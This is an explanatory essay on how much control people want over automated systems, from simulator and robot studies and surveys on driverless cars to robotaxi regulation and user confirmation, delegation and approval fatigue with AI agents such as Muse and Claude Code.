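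Cars whose automation needs constant supervision commonly hand control back to inattentive drivers, to discourage them from looking away. That didn't work in the simulator, where drivers on the Forced drive seemed to look away slightly more than when steering by themselves. The risk with Backup is that it lets people look away for as long as they like. That may be part of its appeal, and it did no harm in the simulator, where there was no other traffic and the automation never failed. Cabrall and colleagues also scored people on how quickly and correctly they changed the CDs, which gave participants a reason to like the version that made this easiest.

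Control passed both ways, but the driver had no button for taking it or giving it up. The car made every switch based on where the driver was looking. Three people wrote that they would rather switch by hand, but most preferred a car that took over the steering without their approval to one that never did.

### Help nobody asked for

An AI assistant that helps with writing or planning rarely takes over as completely as a car does, and its user can usually ignore it. Even so, Harari and Amir (2025) found in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* that unrequested help can put people off.

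In the first study, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help, and others that a message from it had popped up offering to work on ideas. Another two groups read the same about a human colleague. Unrequested help made people feel more threatened, and they were less willing to accept it. The study measured threat with statements such as one saying that the helper made them question their competence.

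The second study, with 571 people, compared two kinds of unrequested help from an AI tool built into presentation software. In one version, the tool offered to help and asked whether to proceed. In the other, it had already produced a draft. A third group had asked for the help.

| Kind of help | Feeling of threat | Willingness to accept it | Likelihood of future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 | 58.7 |
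| Offered, awaiting permission | 2.93 | 4.88 | 51.5 |
| Given without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 | 55.6 |

People felt about as threatened when the tool asked permission as when it went ahead. So asking for approval, as many AI agents do before they act, may not make unrequested help any more welcome. But the tool that asked permission also asked people to upload their data and only promised some ideas, while the tool that went ahead had already used the data to make a draft, which people could presumably ignore. The extra work and the lack of anything to show for it yet could have cancelled out any benefit of asking.

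The effects were also moderate. In both studies, people were about a third of a standard deviation less willing to accept help from an AI when it offered than when they had asked. These are stated attitudes to an imagined event, and someone facing a real deadline might gladly take the draft. People also reacted this way to human colleagues. Compared with requested help, unrequested help raised the feeling of threat by a full point when it came from a colleague and by a third of a point when it came from ChatGPT. The difference arose mainly because people felt so little threatened by a colleague whose help they had requested.

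Horvitz's rule can count such a reaction as a disadvantage of approaching the user. If any unrequested approach bothers the user as much as losing three seconds would, the program in the calendar example should start asking at a probability of 50% instead of 20%. The threshold for acting without asking stays at 90%, because asking and acting bother the user equally. If Harari and Amir are right that offers and uninvited action are equally threatening, a program that annoys people should wait more often, and replacing its actions with questions won't solve the problem.

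People respond better to a machine taking the initiative when they have set the terms for it. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding puzzles by clearing a path for a red car. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which shrank by a cent a second, and people kept part of what was left as a bonus. One group worked alone. A second could press a button to have an AI make some moves, at 5 cents each. A third chose before each puzzle how long they had to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. Both groups with the AI could stop it at any time.

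The button and the timer led to similar progress and similar spending. People with the timer rated the AI as more helpful (5.0 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale) and rated the quality of its help higher. Neither difference was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for how often people had used the help or how far they had got. The timer could have affected both of those, so the adjusted results are suggestive at best.

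Still, people didn't like the AI less for stepping in unprompted. Some said it arrived just when they were stuck, and a few people with the button wished theirs would do the same. The timer works like a simple version of LookOut. A pause is evidence that the person needs help, but here the person chooses how long the pause must be before the AI steps in. Puzzles probably also matter less to people's self-respect than presentations to clients do.

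### The machine's initiative or the right to refuse

None of these studies let people choose, with something at stake, between a machine that may take over and one that may not. But the robot experiments come fairly close to testing what the machine's initiative adds, because operators could take back the controls in both the human-initiative and the mixed-initiative versions. Operators did not let the robot navigate for more of the time with mixed initiative, as they should have if its initiative made them readier to rely on it. In the 16-person simulation, the robot navigated for 58% of the time with human initiative and 53% with mixed initiative. In the trust experiment, the figures were 80% and 77%. In the presentation studies, where people could also refuse, unrequested initiative made them less willing to use the system.

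The right to refuse doesn't fully explain people's preferences either. The drivers couldn't refuse the Backup steering, yet 71% of them liked it best. The robot operators found the work least demanding when only the program could switch, although nobody asked them whether they would choose that arrangement. People can welcome a takeover they can't refuse if it comes at the right moment and spares them something they would rather not do. The stakes were low, however. A driver on a real road has more reason to want to be able to override the system, which may be why many people in surveys want driverless cars to keep a steering wheel.

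Mixed initiative alone probably doesn't make people more willing to use a machine. Being able to refuse a takeover is likely to matter more, because it limits the harm from a badly timed one, but the takeover can still be unwelcome. In the presentation studies, people could decline the offer and were still bothered by it.

People also seem to like switching for its own sake. In the simulated maze, operators who could switch did so more than ten times a run, while the program got a better time with only about three switches. Those who switched often with human initiative also switched often with mixed initiative, which suggests that switching was more a personal habit than a response to the robot's difficulties. Removing people's ability to switch might improve results but make the robot less popular.

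Letting a machine set its own level of autonomy can help a team. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 50 people worked with a robot to sort deliveries in a simulated office. Teams did best when the robot adjusted its autonomy to the situation, and people rated that version the most intelligent. But people who set the level themselves may choose less autonomy. The same paper describes a study by Alan and colleagues in which people chose how much an AI system did for them when they switched electricity tariffs. Nobody chose full autonomy; half chose a semi-autonomous setting and half stayed at the lowest level.

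## Cars with and without a steering wheel

In surveys, drivers too have mostly wanted cars that are less than fully autonomous. Schoettle and Sivak (2016), in *Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation*, asked 618 licensed American drivers which of three kinds of car they would prefer. About 46% chose a car with no self-driving, 39% a partly self-driving one and under 16% a completely self-driving one. The researchers also asked whether a completely self-driving car should still have a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, so that a driver could take over if desired, and 94.5% said yes.

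While 15.5% of respondents preferred a completely self-driving car, only 5.5% would have done without controls, so at least about 65% of those who preferred full self-driving must still have wanted controls. Drivers aged 30 to 44 were more than twice as likely as those aged 60 and over to prefer full self-driving (22% against 10%), but at least 93% of every age group wanted controls.

Hardly any of these drivers can have ridden in a self-driving car, so they were judging the idea of one. Their answers still show that full automation worried them more, since 37% would be very concerned about riding in a completely self-driving car, compared with 17% for a partly self-driving one. The answers also suggest that opinions were fairly stable, because the same questions had produced nearly the same percentages a year earlier. But they are a poor guide to what people will use, because the drivers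 didn't have to weigh the drawbacks of a steering wheel, which takes up room, adds to the price and could tempt a nervous passenger to grab it at the wrong moment.

Asking people about a steering wheel also reminds them that they might want one. In *Older Adult Willingness to Use Fully Autonomous Vehicle (FAV) Ride Sharing*, Siegfried, Bayne and colleagues (2021) asked 124 Americans aged 65 and over an open question about what features or services would make them willing to ride in a driverless ride-share car. Most (59%) said they weren't willing to use such a service, and 21% said they were. The most common request, from 31 people, was a proven safety record. Only four asked for a way to override the car, and one of them added that a well-engineered car wouldn't need it because it would detect dangers long before a passenger could.

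The count of four probably understates how many people want control. People who had already refused to ride had little reason to list features, and some of them did say they would want more control in bad weather or at traffic lights. Respondents were also thinking of a hired car, which passengers don't expect to drive. Still, four people out of 124 is far below 95%. Most people seem to want a steering wheel when offered one, but it may not be the first feature they think of.

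### Opinion since 2016

The motoring organisation AAA has surveyed Americans about self-driving cars every year since 2016. In its 2025 survey, six in ten said they would be afraid to ride in one, and 13% trusted the technology, up from 9% a year earlier. The survey also found that 53% of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi (a driverless taxi).

Over a longer period, opinion has moved towards partial automation. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses yearly surveys of licensed drivers who knew at least a little about the subject. Their preferences shifted towards Level 2, at which the car steers and controls its speed under the driver's constant supervision, and they came to trust it more and see it as safer. They became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis and private cars at Level 5, which could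 drive themselves anywhere and in all conditions. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026) cites a Gallup poll with similar results, in which more Americans in 2025 than in 2018 thought the safest cars were those that humans mostly or entirely operate.

In the AAA Foundation's surveys, drivers' most common concern at every level of automation was a malfunction. This fits the explanation that people want control so they can deal with errors. But the same drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and underground railways, where passengers can't drive either, so a lack of controls evidently doesn't put people off every machine. Train passengers never had any controls to give up, and a train on rails has fewer ways to go wrong. Similarly, lifts once had human operators and now leave passengers with buttons for the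 floor, the doors and an alarm. It is hard to know whether the buttons reassured people or people just got used to lifts that worked.

The public is sceptical in more recent polls, but how sceptical depends on the question. The table compares an August 2025 YouGov poll with polls by Pew Research Center (2026) and in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026).

| Poll of US adults | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
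|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 (1,002 people) | Which taxi would you choose if cost and convenience were equal? | 9% driverless | 78% human driver |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 (5,119 people) | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 23% at least somewhat | 71% not too or not at all |
| YouGov, May 2026 (1,112 people) | How enthusiastic are you about the development of driverless cars? | 32% very or somewhat | 61% not very or not at all |

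People respond least favorably to driverless cars when they have to choose between one and a human driver, and most favorably when they are asked only for an opinion about progress. None of these three questions mentions a steering wheel, so the answers can't show how much of the unease comes from having no control. Respondents who prefer a human driver may want someone to talk to or to help with the luggage. In the study by Siegfried and colleagues, thirteen people said they would rather have a driver, and three of them mentioned conversation and company.

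### Taking over at short notice

Drivers who choose Level 2 keep the final say but must be ready to use it at any moment. At Level 3, drivers may stop watching the road while the car drives, but must take over when the car signals them to. In both cases the human is the backup, and to be useful must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and respond correctly.

At 110 km/h, a car covers about 30 metres a second. Suppose it asks the driver to take over, and she needs two seconds to look up and take hold of the wheel, then three more to understand why it has asked for help. She will have travelled about 150 metres before she does anything useful. If the hazard is 100 metres ahead, she will reach it before she can use her control over the car.

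When Schoettle and Sivak asked how a partly self-driving car should alert the driver to take over, 59% of respondents wanted sound, vibration and a visual warning together. A loud alert can help the driver notice sooner, but it doesn't indicate what a cyclist ahead is about to do. A car that has misread the road may not give an alert at all, because it hasn't detected the error. The handover itself can also go badly, as it did for the distracted drivers in the simulator study by Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter.

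Making the car more reliable doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the driver's behaviour may change too. For crashes that the driver could have prevented,

crashes per kilometre = failures per kilometre × share of failures the driver misses

Suppose a driver misses one in twenty of an automated car's failures, and an update then makes failures ten times rarer. After months without a failure, the driver watches less closely, gets no practice at stepping in, and misses half of the failures that remain. The crash rate is the same as before the update. These numbers are invented, but they show why a nearly perfect car can be hard to supervise. A driver might reasonably feel safer in such a car, despite being less able to step in when it fails.

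Drivers increasingly prefer Level 2 and consider it safer, but in a sudden emergency they may have much less control than they think. Robotaxis, which operate at Level 4, avoid this problem because they don't depend on the passenger to deal with a failure.

### Taking out the wheel

A car that never needs its passengers to drive does not need a steering wheel, but American safety standards made it difficult to remove because they assume that a human driver is looking through the windscreen and pressing a brake pedal. On July 30, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, exempted a robotaxi made by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox from parts of eight of these standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility and brakes. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, no passenger vehicle without manual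 driving controls had received this type of exemption before. NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of the cars a year for two years.

Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that NHTSA acknowledges it has no performance requirements for a system that replaces a human driver, and no authority to demand safer driving from such a system when deciding on an exemption. It could ask, for example, whether the car stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. The exemption is therefore not a finding that the car drives well. The president of a safety group told Axios that regulators seemed to favour mass deployment without evidence that the cars were safe.

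NHTSA has kept some power over how Zoox uses the cars. The exemption depends on Operational Authorizations, which NHTSA may expand as the driving technology matures. NHTSA is also paying for a three-year project to gather evidence for the first performance standards for automated driving. The exemption expires after two years, so Zoox may well be carrying passengers in cars without a steering wheel before there is any federal standard for the system that drives them.

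On September 3, 2026, Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals, onto the streets of Austin, Texas. ABC News notes that passengers have no way to take control in an emergency. Tesla had not asked for an exemption and was relying on changes to the rules that would let it certify the car itself. Its earlier robotaxis in Austin had a wheel and pedals, and at first a safety driver rode along. Federal regulators are also investigating the partial self-driving software that Tesla sells to drivers, including its role in several crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility. A supervising human may also see the danger late in these conditions.

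### What riders can still do

A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination but can't take over the driving. In a car run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, she can also call a support agent or end the trip early by asking the car to pull over. Asking for a stop helps if the car is lost or she feels unwell, but not if the car is about to hit something, because pulling over safely takes time.

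Waymo's remote staff can also influence a trip by helping cars that need it. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 such occasions in California between July and September 2026, or about four for every 100 rides. But the cars drove almost half of their miles without a rider. If they need help equally often with and without one, a passenger would be aboard for only about two of those four occasions. Human help is therefore quite common in a "driverless" service.

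Many people accept these terms. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as in April 2025, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports. In early November Sacra (2026) still put the figure at "more than 500,000", so it is unclear how much the service had grown since March. More precise figures from California show that Waymo completed 1.53 million rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier, but its total for the quarter was 3% below the previous quarter's. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, which may explain some of that drop.

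Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel, so their ridership can't show whether people mind its absence. It does show that people will travel without being able to take over, because passengers must not touch the wheel. Zoox's cars, which have no wheel, provide better evidence. The company said in July that more than half a million people had ridden in them, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). But those rides were free, and people may try a free ride in an odd-looking car once out of curiosity. Zoox planned to start charging fares in Las Vegas in August 2026 (Vimal, 2026), and paying passengers would be stronger evidence.

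### Why ridership and polls can disagree

Waymo's service has grown quickly even though only 9% of Americans would pick a driverless taxi. In a country with roughly 270 million adults, 9% is about 24 million people. If each took one ride a week, they would need almost 50 times as many rides as Waymo provides. Ridership could therefore keep rising for years without any sceptics changing their minds. So far it probably depends more on how many cars and cities the companies can add than on public opinion.

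To measure uptake, a researcher would have to know how many people chose a human driver when a robotaxi was available at the same price and with the same wait. Ride counts leave those people out. A count of a thousand rides could also come from a thousand passengers who each tried a robotaxi once or from a hundred who each took ten trips.

Repeat use is more informative than a first ride, since novelty wears off. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo retention leads Uber, Lyft as it expands coverage area* used credit card records and found that more than a third of Waymo's customers returned 13 quarters after their first ride, a higher share than for Uber or Lyft. Having no control over the car clearly didn't stop these people from returning. But customers who first rode more than three years ago must have been among Waymo's first, and people who seek out a new technology early are more likely than others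 to keep using it.

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo with 9,493 in the same places who didn't. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the adopters' combined trips with Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose by 11%, while the other group's fell. But Uber trips fell at almost the same rate in both groups. The adopters were unusually heavy users and may simply have been travelling more. They still appear to use human drivers, so people can ride robotaxis regularly without preferring them for every trip.

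Riders also select themselves, sometimes through a company's sign-up list. In Dallas, Waymo carried only people from an interest list until August 2026, nearly 150,000 of them by the time the service opened to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). People who found the idea of riding in a driverless car frightening had no reason to join the list.

### Does riding replace the wish for control?

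The market research company J.D. Power (2024) found that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi had confidence in fully automated cars, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of non-riders in the general population. J.D. Power takes this as a sign that experience builds trust.

Self-selection alone could produce the difference within those cities. For example, 400 of 1,000 residents might already be confident in driverless cars. If 100 of them and 30 of the other 600 try a robotaxi, and the rides change nobody's mind, confident people will make up 100 of the 130 riders (77%) and 300 of the 870 non-riders (34%). These are almost exactly the percentages that J.D. Power found.

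Asking people whether their own trust changed avoids part of this problem. In an earlier survey by J.D. Power (2023), 47% of riders said they had gained trust during a ride. CBT News adds that another 51% had kept a high level of trust throughout. This is some evidence that a ride can reassure people. But J.D. Power describes these riders as adopters of new technology, and about half of them trusted the cars before they got in, so more reluctant passengers might react differently. The riders were also reporting the change afterwards, and people don't always remember accurately how worried they were.

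Polls also may not reliably identify who has ridden in a driverless car. In February 2026, 5% of adults told Pew Research Center that they ride in driverless cars, and soon afterwards a survey of 8,567 adults by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas found that about 7% had ever done so. That 7% would be about 19 million people, but Waymo had given just over 20 million rides in total. Other companies also offer rides, and some rides carry several people, but many customers ride repeatedly, so some respondents were probably thinking of a car with driver assistance. If so, polls that compare "riders" with everyone else may count some people as riders who have never been in a driverless car.

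Even if trust really did increase, people might still want some control, such as a stop button. In J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles*, 77% of riders preferred a robotaxi to a car with a human driver at the same fare, but only in one of the situations the survey described. Riders wouldn't have driven in either car, so their answers are about who should control the car when the passenger doesn't. That may be the more natural comparison for a taxi, but with a car of their own, people would be giving up control they have now.

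The forecasting experiments suggest that the wish for control could fade. People who had been able to adjust a model's forecasts were more likely than others to use it later without adjustment. Robotaxi passengers, however, start with no control over the driving, so they can't discover through having it that they seldom need it. A Level 2 driver can, but she may wrongly conclude that a car that rarely needs her help in ordinary traffic is ready to drive without it.

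A convincing before-and-after study would ask people whether they wanted a wheel, give rides to a random half, and then ask everyone again. The half without rides is necessary because opinions also change with the news. It would help if people had to give something up for the controls, for instance by paying slightly more. Tesla could run something close to this in Austin, where it has robotaxis both with and without a wheel. If passengers could choose between them at the same fare, the extra minutes they were willing to wait for a steering wheel would show how much they valued it, even if they could never use it.

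## AI agents that act for their users

Users of AI agents, like robotaxi passengers, choose a goal and leave the rest to a machine. But an agent's tasks vary far more than taxi rides do. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that can order groceries online or call customer service for its user. Users of agents also have more chances than passengers to step in along the way.

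### Five ways to control a purchase

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a vacuum cleaner. She can set limits before it starts, such as a maximum price of $200 and only shops that accept returns. The agent may then show her a plan to compare reviews, pick three models and order the cheapest, which she can approve or change. Once the agent has filled a basket, it can wait for her to confirm the payment. She can interrupt it at any time. Afterwards, she may be able to undo the purchase by cancelling the order or returning the vacuum cleaner.

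These controls catch different mistakes. A spending limit works even when she isn't paying attention and, if her bank enforces it, even when the agent exceeds its instructions. But it won't stop the agent from buying a bad vacuum cleaner for $180. Approving the plan lets her correct a misunderstanding early, such as when she wanted a cordless model, but she can't tell from the plan that the agent will later order two by accident. She can interrupt the agent only if she is watching. She can return a vacuum cleaner with a little trouble, but she can't get her money back for a non-refundable flight.

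Confirming the payment comes closest to the final say that people had in the forecasting experiments, because the user sees the actual product and price. But she can only accept or refuse what the agent has found, and she doesn't see the offers it passed over. Those offers could matter, because Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

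*Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes Muse, an AI agent that draws up its own plan and carries it out once the user authorises it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps ensure that Muse does nothing online that the user hasn't approved. The user therefore decides what Muse may do but relies partly on another agent to enforce that decision.

### What people would hand over

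*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They answered on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

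People were most willing to hand over travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), followed by learning, household management and personal finance. Work, physical health and creative tasks all averaged between 1.9 and 2.0, and mental health had the lowest average, 1.51. The table shows how opinion divided in three of these areas.

| Area | Average (0 to 4) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
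|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10% | 21% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 19% | 17% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 32% | 10% |

The average for finance was middling, but people were split, with nearly as many wanting to hand over everything as wanting to hand over nothing. Even for mental health, about two-thirds wanted some help from AI. Across all nine areas, 16% of answers were "none", 15% "the entire amount", and the other 69% fell in between.

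Wheeler and colleagues then tested which answers predicted wanting more automation, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. For each additional point of trust on a five-point scale, people scored 0.47 points higher on the automation scale. People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to take the lead (0.20 per point), had already used AI for that task (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted less if they worried that handing over the task would make life less exciting or fulfilling (0.08 per point).

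These are correlations between answers that people gave within a few minutes of each other, and wanting an AI to lead is nearly the same as wanting automation. The result for fulfilment is more informative because it suggests a reason, unrelated to the agent's mistakes, for people to keep doing a task themselves. Someone who enjoys planning holidays loses that enjoyment by handing the task over, even if the agent plans a better holiday.

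Worries about privacy made no difference once the other answers were held constant, although people worried much more about privacy in finance and mental health than in learning. Privacy may still matter, because if these worries make people trust an agent less, holding trust constant removes that part of their effect from the results.

### Do people want the final say?

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work while the person keeps some involvement, oversight or final authority. They base this mainly on an open question, in which anyone who wanted at least a little automation described how the AI should do the task. A researcher sorted 2,156 answers into eight categories, and an answer could fall into more than one. People asked for assistance, such as suggestions or explanations, in 66.2% of answers and asked the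 AI to do the task itself in 48.0%. Both requests appeared in 25.6%. People explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose, override or make the final decision in only 8.8% of answers.

After subtracting the overlap, 40.6% of answers asked for assistance but not for the AI to do the task, and 22.4% asked it to do the task without mentioning assistance. The most common wish was therefore for help that involved no autonomy to limit. The 25.6% who wanted both come closer to the researchers' description, but that group would include someone who wants an agent to book a flight and suggest restaurants and doesn't keep a veto over anything. The clearest examples in the paper, such as a participant who wanted to approve any appointment before the agent confirmed it, fit the definition of the 8.8% group, only about 190 answers.

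However, 8.8% probably underestimates how many people want the final say. Wheeler and colleagues' open question didn't mention approval, and people often leave out what they take for granted. The surveys about driverless cars likewise found far more demand for manual controls when they asked about them directly. In addition, people who wanted no AI at all never saw the open question.

The survey shows that people usually want an AI system to do only part of a task, but not whether most of them insist on approving its actions. Researchers could find out by offering people the same agent with and without a final approval step and seeing which they choose.

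A larger study of paid work gives stronger support for the idea that people want to stay involved. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts and covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. According to a summary by Wheeler and colleagues, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted people to have a larger part than the experts thought technically necessary. Workers have reasons beyond technical necessity to want people involved, since they may lose their jobs to an agent or have to answer for its mistakes. The experts were judging the technology of early 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may now be wider unless workers have changed their minds too.

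### Asking before acting

A chatbot acts by making a tool call. It writes a structured request, for instance to look up the status of a payment, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the answer. A designer can put a confirmation step between the request and the action.

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, tested how people respond when a chatbot asks before acting. They had 451 employed adults apply for a business trip by chatting with a German-language chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned to a version that asked first or one that acted as soon as the conversation contained enough information. They then rated their trust in the chatbot, their sense of autonomy, and how transparent, easy to use and useful the chatbot was.

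The confirmation step significantly changed the five ratings taken together, and age was an important factor in how people responded. But a combined test can detect a difference even if confirmation improves some ratings and worsens others, so the result doesn't establish that people prefer to confirm. Each participant was also assigned only one version, so the experiment didn't measure uptake.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested control over an agent's plan separately from control over its actions. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan. Some could check each step and approve it, give feedback or choose a different action. Others could do both or neither. The next table gives the share of participants whose task ended correctly.

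| Task | No involvement | Check steps | Edit plan | Edit plan and check steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set and change an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent's plan combined two transactions in one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan could split the step, but few succeeded. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing made it worse. In the trip task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each step helped there, though more than three-quarters of the people who checked still ended up with the wrong result. Across all six tasks, user involvement made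 no reliable difference.

People mostly couldn't tell which plans needed their help. Among those who had to accept the agent's plan as it was, 80% to 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked, and 94% to 97% trusted the alarm plan, which nearly always did. Most people missed the flaw in the currency plan even though it was visible, unlike the flaws in the bad recommendations in Sele and Chugunova's experiment.

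Being involved didn't make people trust the agent more, and it made the work more demanding. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, people who could adjust a model were more satisfied with it. Reorganising a plan with three levels of steps takes much more effort than moving a forecast by a few points, and that effort may have cancelled out the appeal of having control.

Better tools might reduce that effort. In *Semantic Commit* (2025), Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues had 12 people update lists such as an AI assistant's notes about its user. One tool highlighted where new information conflicted with old and let people settle each conflict. Participants seemed more engaged with it than with a more automated tool but didn't report a significantly higher workload. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference in workload.

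The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A current agent would make far fewer mistakes on such tasks, so the alarm task may be a better guide to the present than the currency task. As agents' plans become more reliable, a larger share of users' edits will be to plans that were already right. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

### Sending an email and deleting a record

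People want an agent to ask before some actions more than others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each of five tasks, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average rating was 4.65 when it emailed a professor, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks, which included finding a deadline and planning a schedule.

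All 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was the lack of a confirmation step. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which people feel when an agent acts without their approval, even if they think it did the job well. Under Horvitz's rule for acting or asking, the agent should also ask here, because an unwanted email does more harm than a few seconds' delay.

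High stakes alone didn't make students want to approve the agent's actions. In another task, the agent worked out which version of an assignment to submit, and a mistake could have hurt the student's grade. Yet students wanted approval least in that task (2.40), probably because the agent only gave advice and they could check it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to approve actions that they can't reverse and that others will see. Only the email task combined these two features, so the study can't separate their effects, as the researchers acknowledge. The students also rated the email as the least successful result, which may explain part of their lower trust in that task.

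If people are wary of irreversible actions, they should prefer to delete things themselves. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) could observe whether they do in *Delegating or Doing?*, in which 73 undergraduates carried out 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group had only the usual buttons and forms, a second could also ask an AI assistant to do things, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

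Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task for both deletions and lookups, and 0.25 for updates, which are less destructive than deletions. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that students avoided delegating deletions.

The two studies may differ because an email can go wrong in many ways, through its tone, its details or what it leaves out, so there is something to review. Someone who asks an assistant to delete a particular post has already made the only important decision. Higher stakes probably don't explain the difference, because the email students also worked with invented documents and a test account. The studies also measured different things. The first group of students reported what they wanted after the agent had surprised them, while the second group just did their tasks. A count of messages can't show whether people worded their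 requests more carefully when they were deleting something.

How much students used the assistant depended more on the individual student than on what they were doing. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation, and some students hardly relied on the assistant even in the group instructed to do so. An agent with one fixed rule about when to ask will therefore annoy some users by asking too often and alarm others by asking too rarely.

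### Ten million users

While people were telling researchers they would be cautious, many were signing up for agents that can spend their money. Meta made Muse available on September 8, 2026. Osmonbekov reports that six weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

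The two countries have roughly 300 million adults between them, so about 3% had set up Muse and under 1% used it every day. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases. A product can therefore gain millions of users quickly while most people remain cautious, as Waymo's service did. Muse may also have gained users because it is free for ordinary use. In half of the survey answers, people valued an automated service at $5 a month or less, and in about 30% they valued it at nothing.

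Muse waits for the user's authorisation, so users keep the final say. It could suit both people who want to approve every purchase and people who want an agent to do the shopping. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also advertises an agent that suggests ideas without being asked. Harari and Amir found that unrequested help makes people feel threatened, but people who install a personal agent may object less than most.

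Zuckerberg's figures don't show how much control people want, because they omit how many users let Muse buy anything, how closely users checked what they approved and how often they returned purchases. A high average could come from a few expensive orders. The figures also cover only one agent. Comparable figures for OpenAI's Dots would help separate general demand for agents from Meta's ability to promote its own. The most useful test would be to let users choose between confirming each purchase and letting the agent buy anything below a limit, then count how many had switched in each direction after a few months.

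### When approval becomes a formality

Agents that write software provide the best evidence of how habits change, because programmers use them for hours at a time and the agents often ask for permission. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions, including many with its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that the share rose to more than 40% as users gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

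Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual, which would be a sensible way to supervise a capable agent. But more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision, because users who have turned approvals off must interrupt the agent to stop a step they could otherwise have refused. People with hundreds of sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and the agent was improving while they used it. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

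People who keep approval prompts turned on may still stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The makers of Cursor, another programming tool, have seen the same problem. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it shows them.

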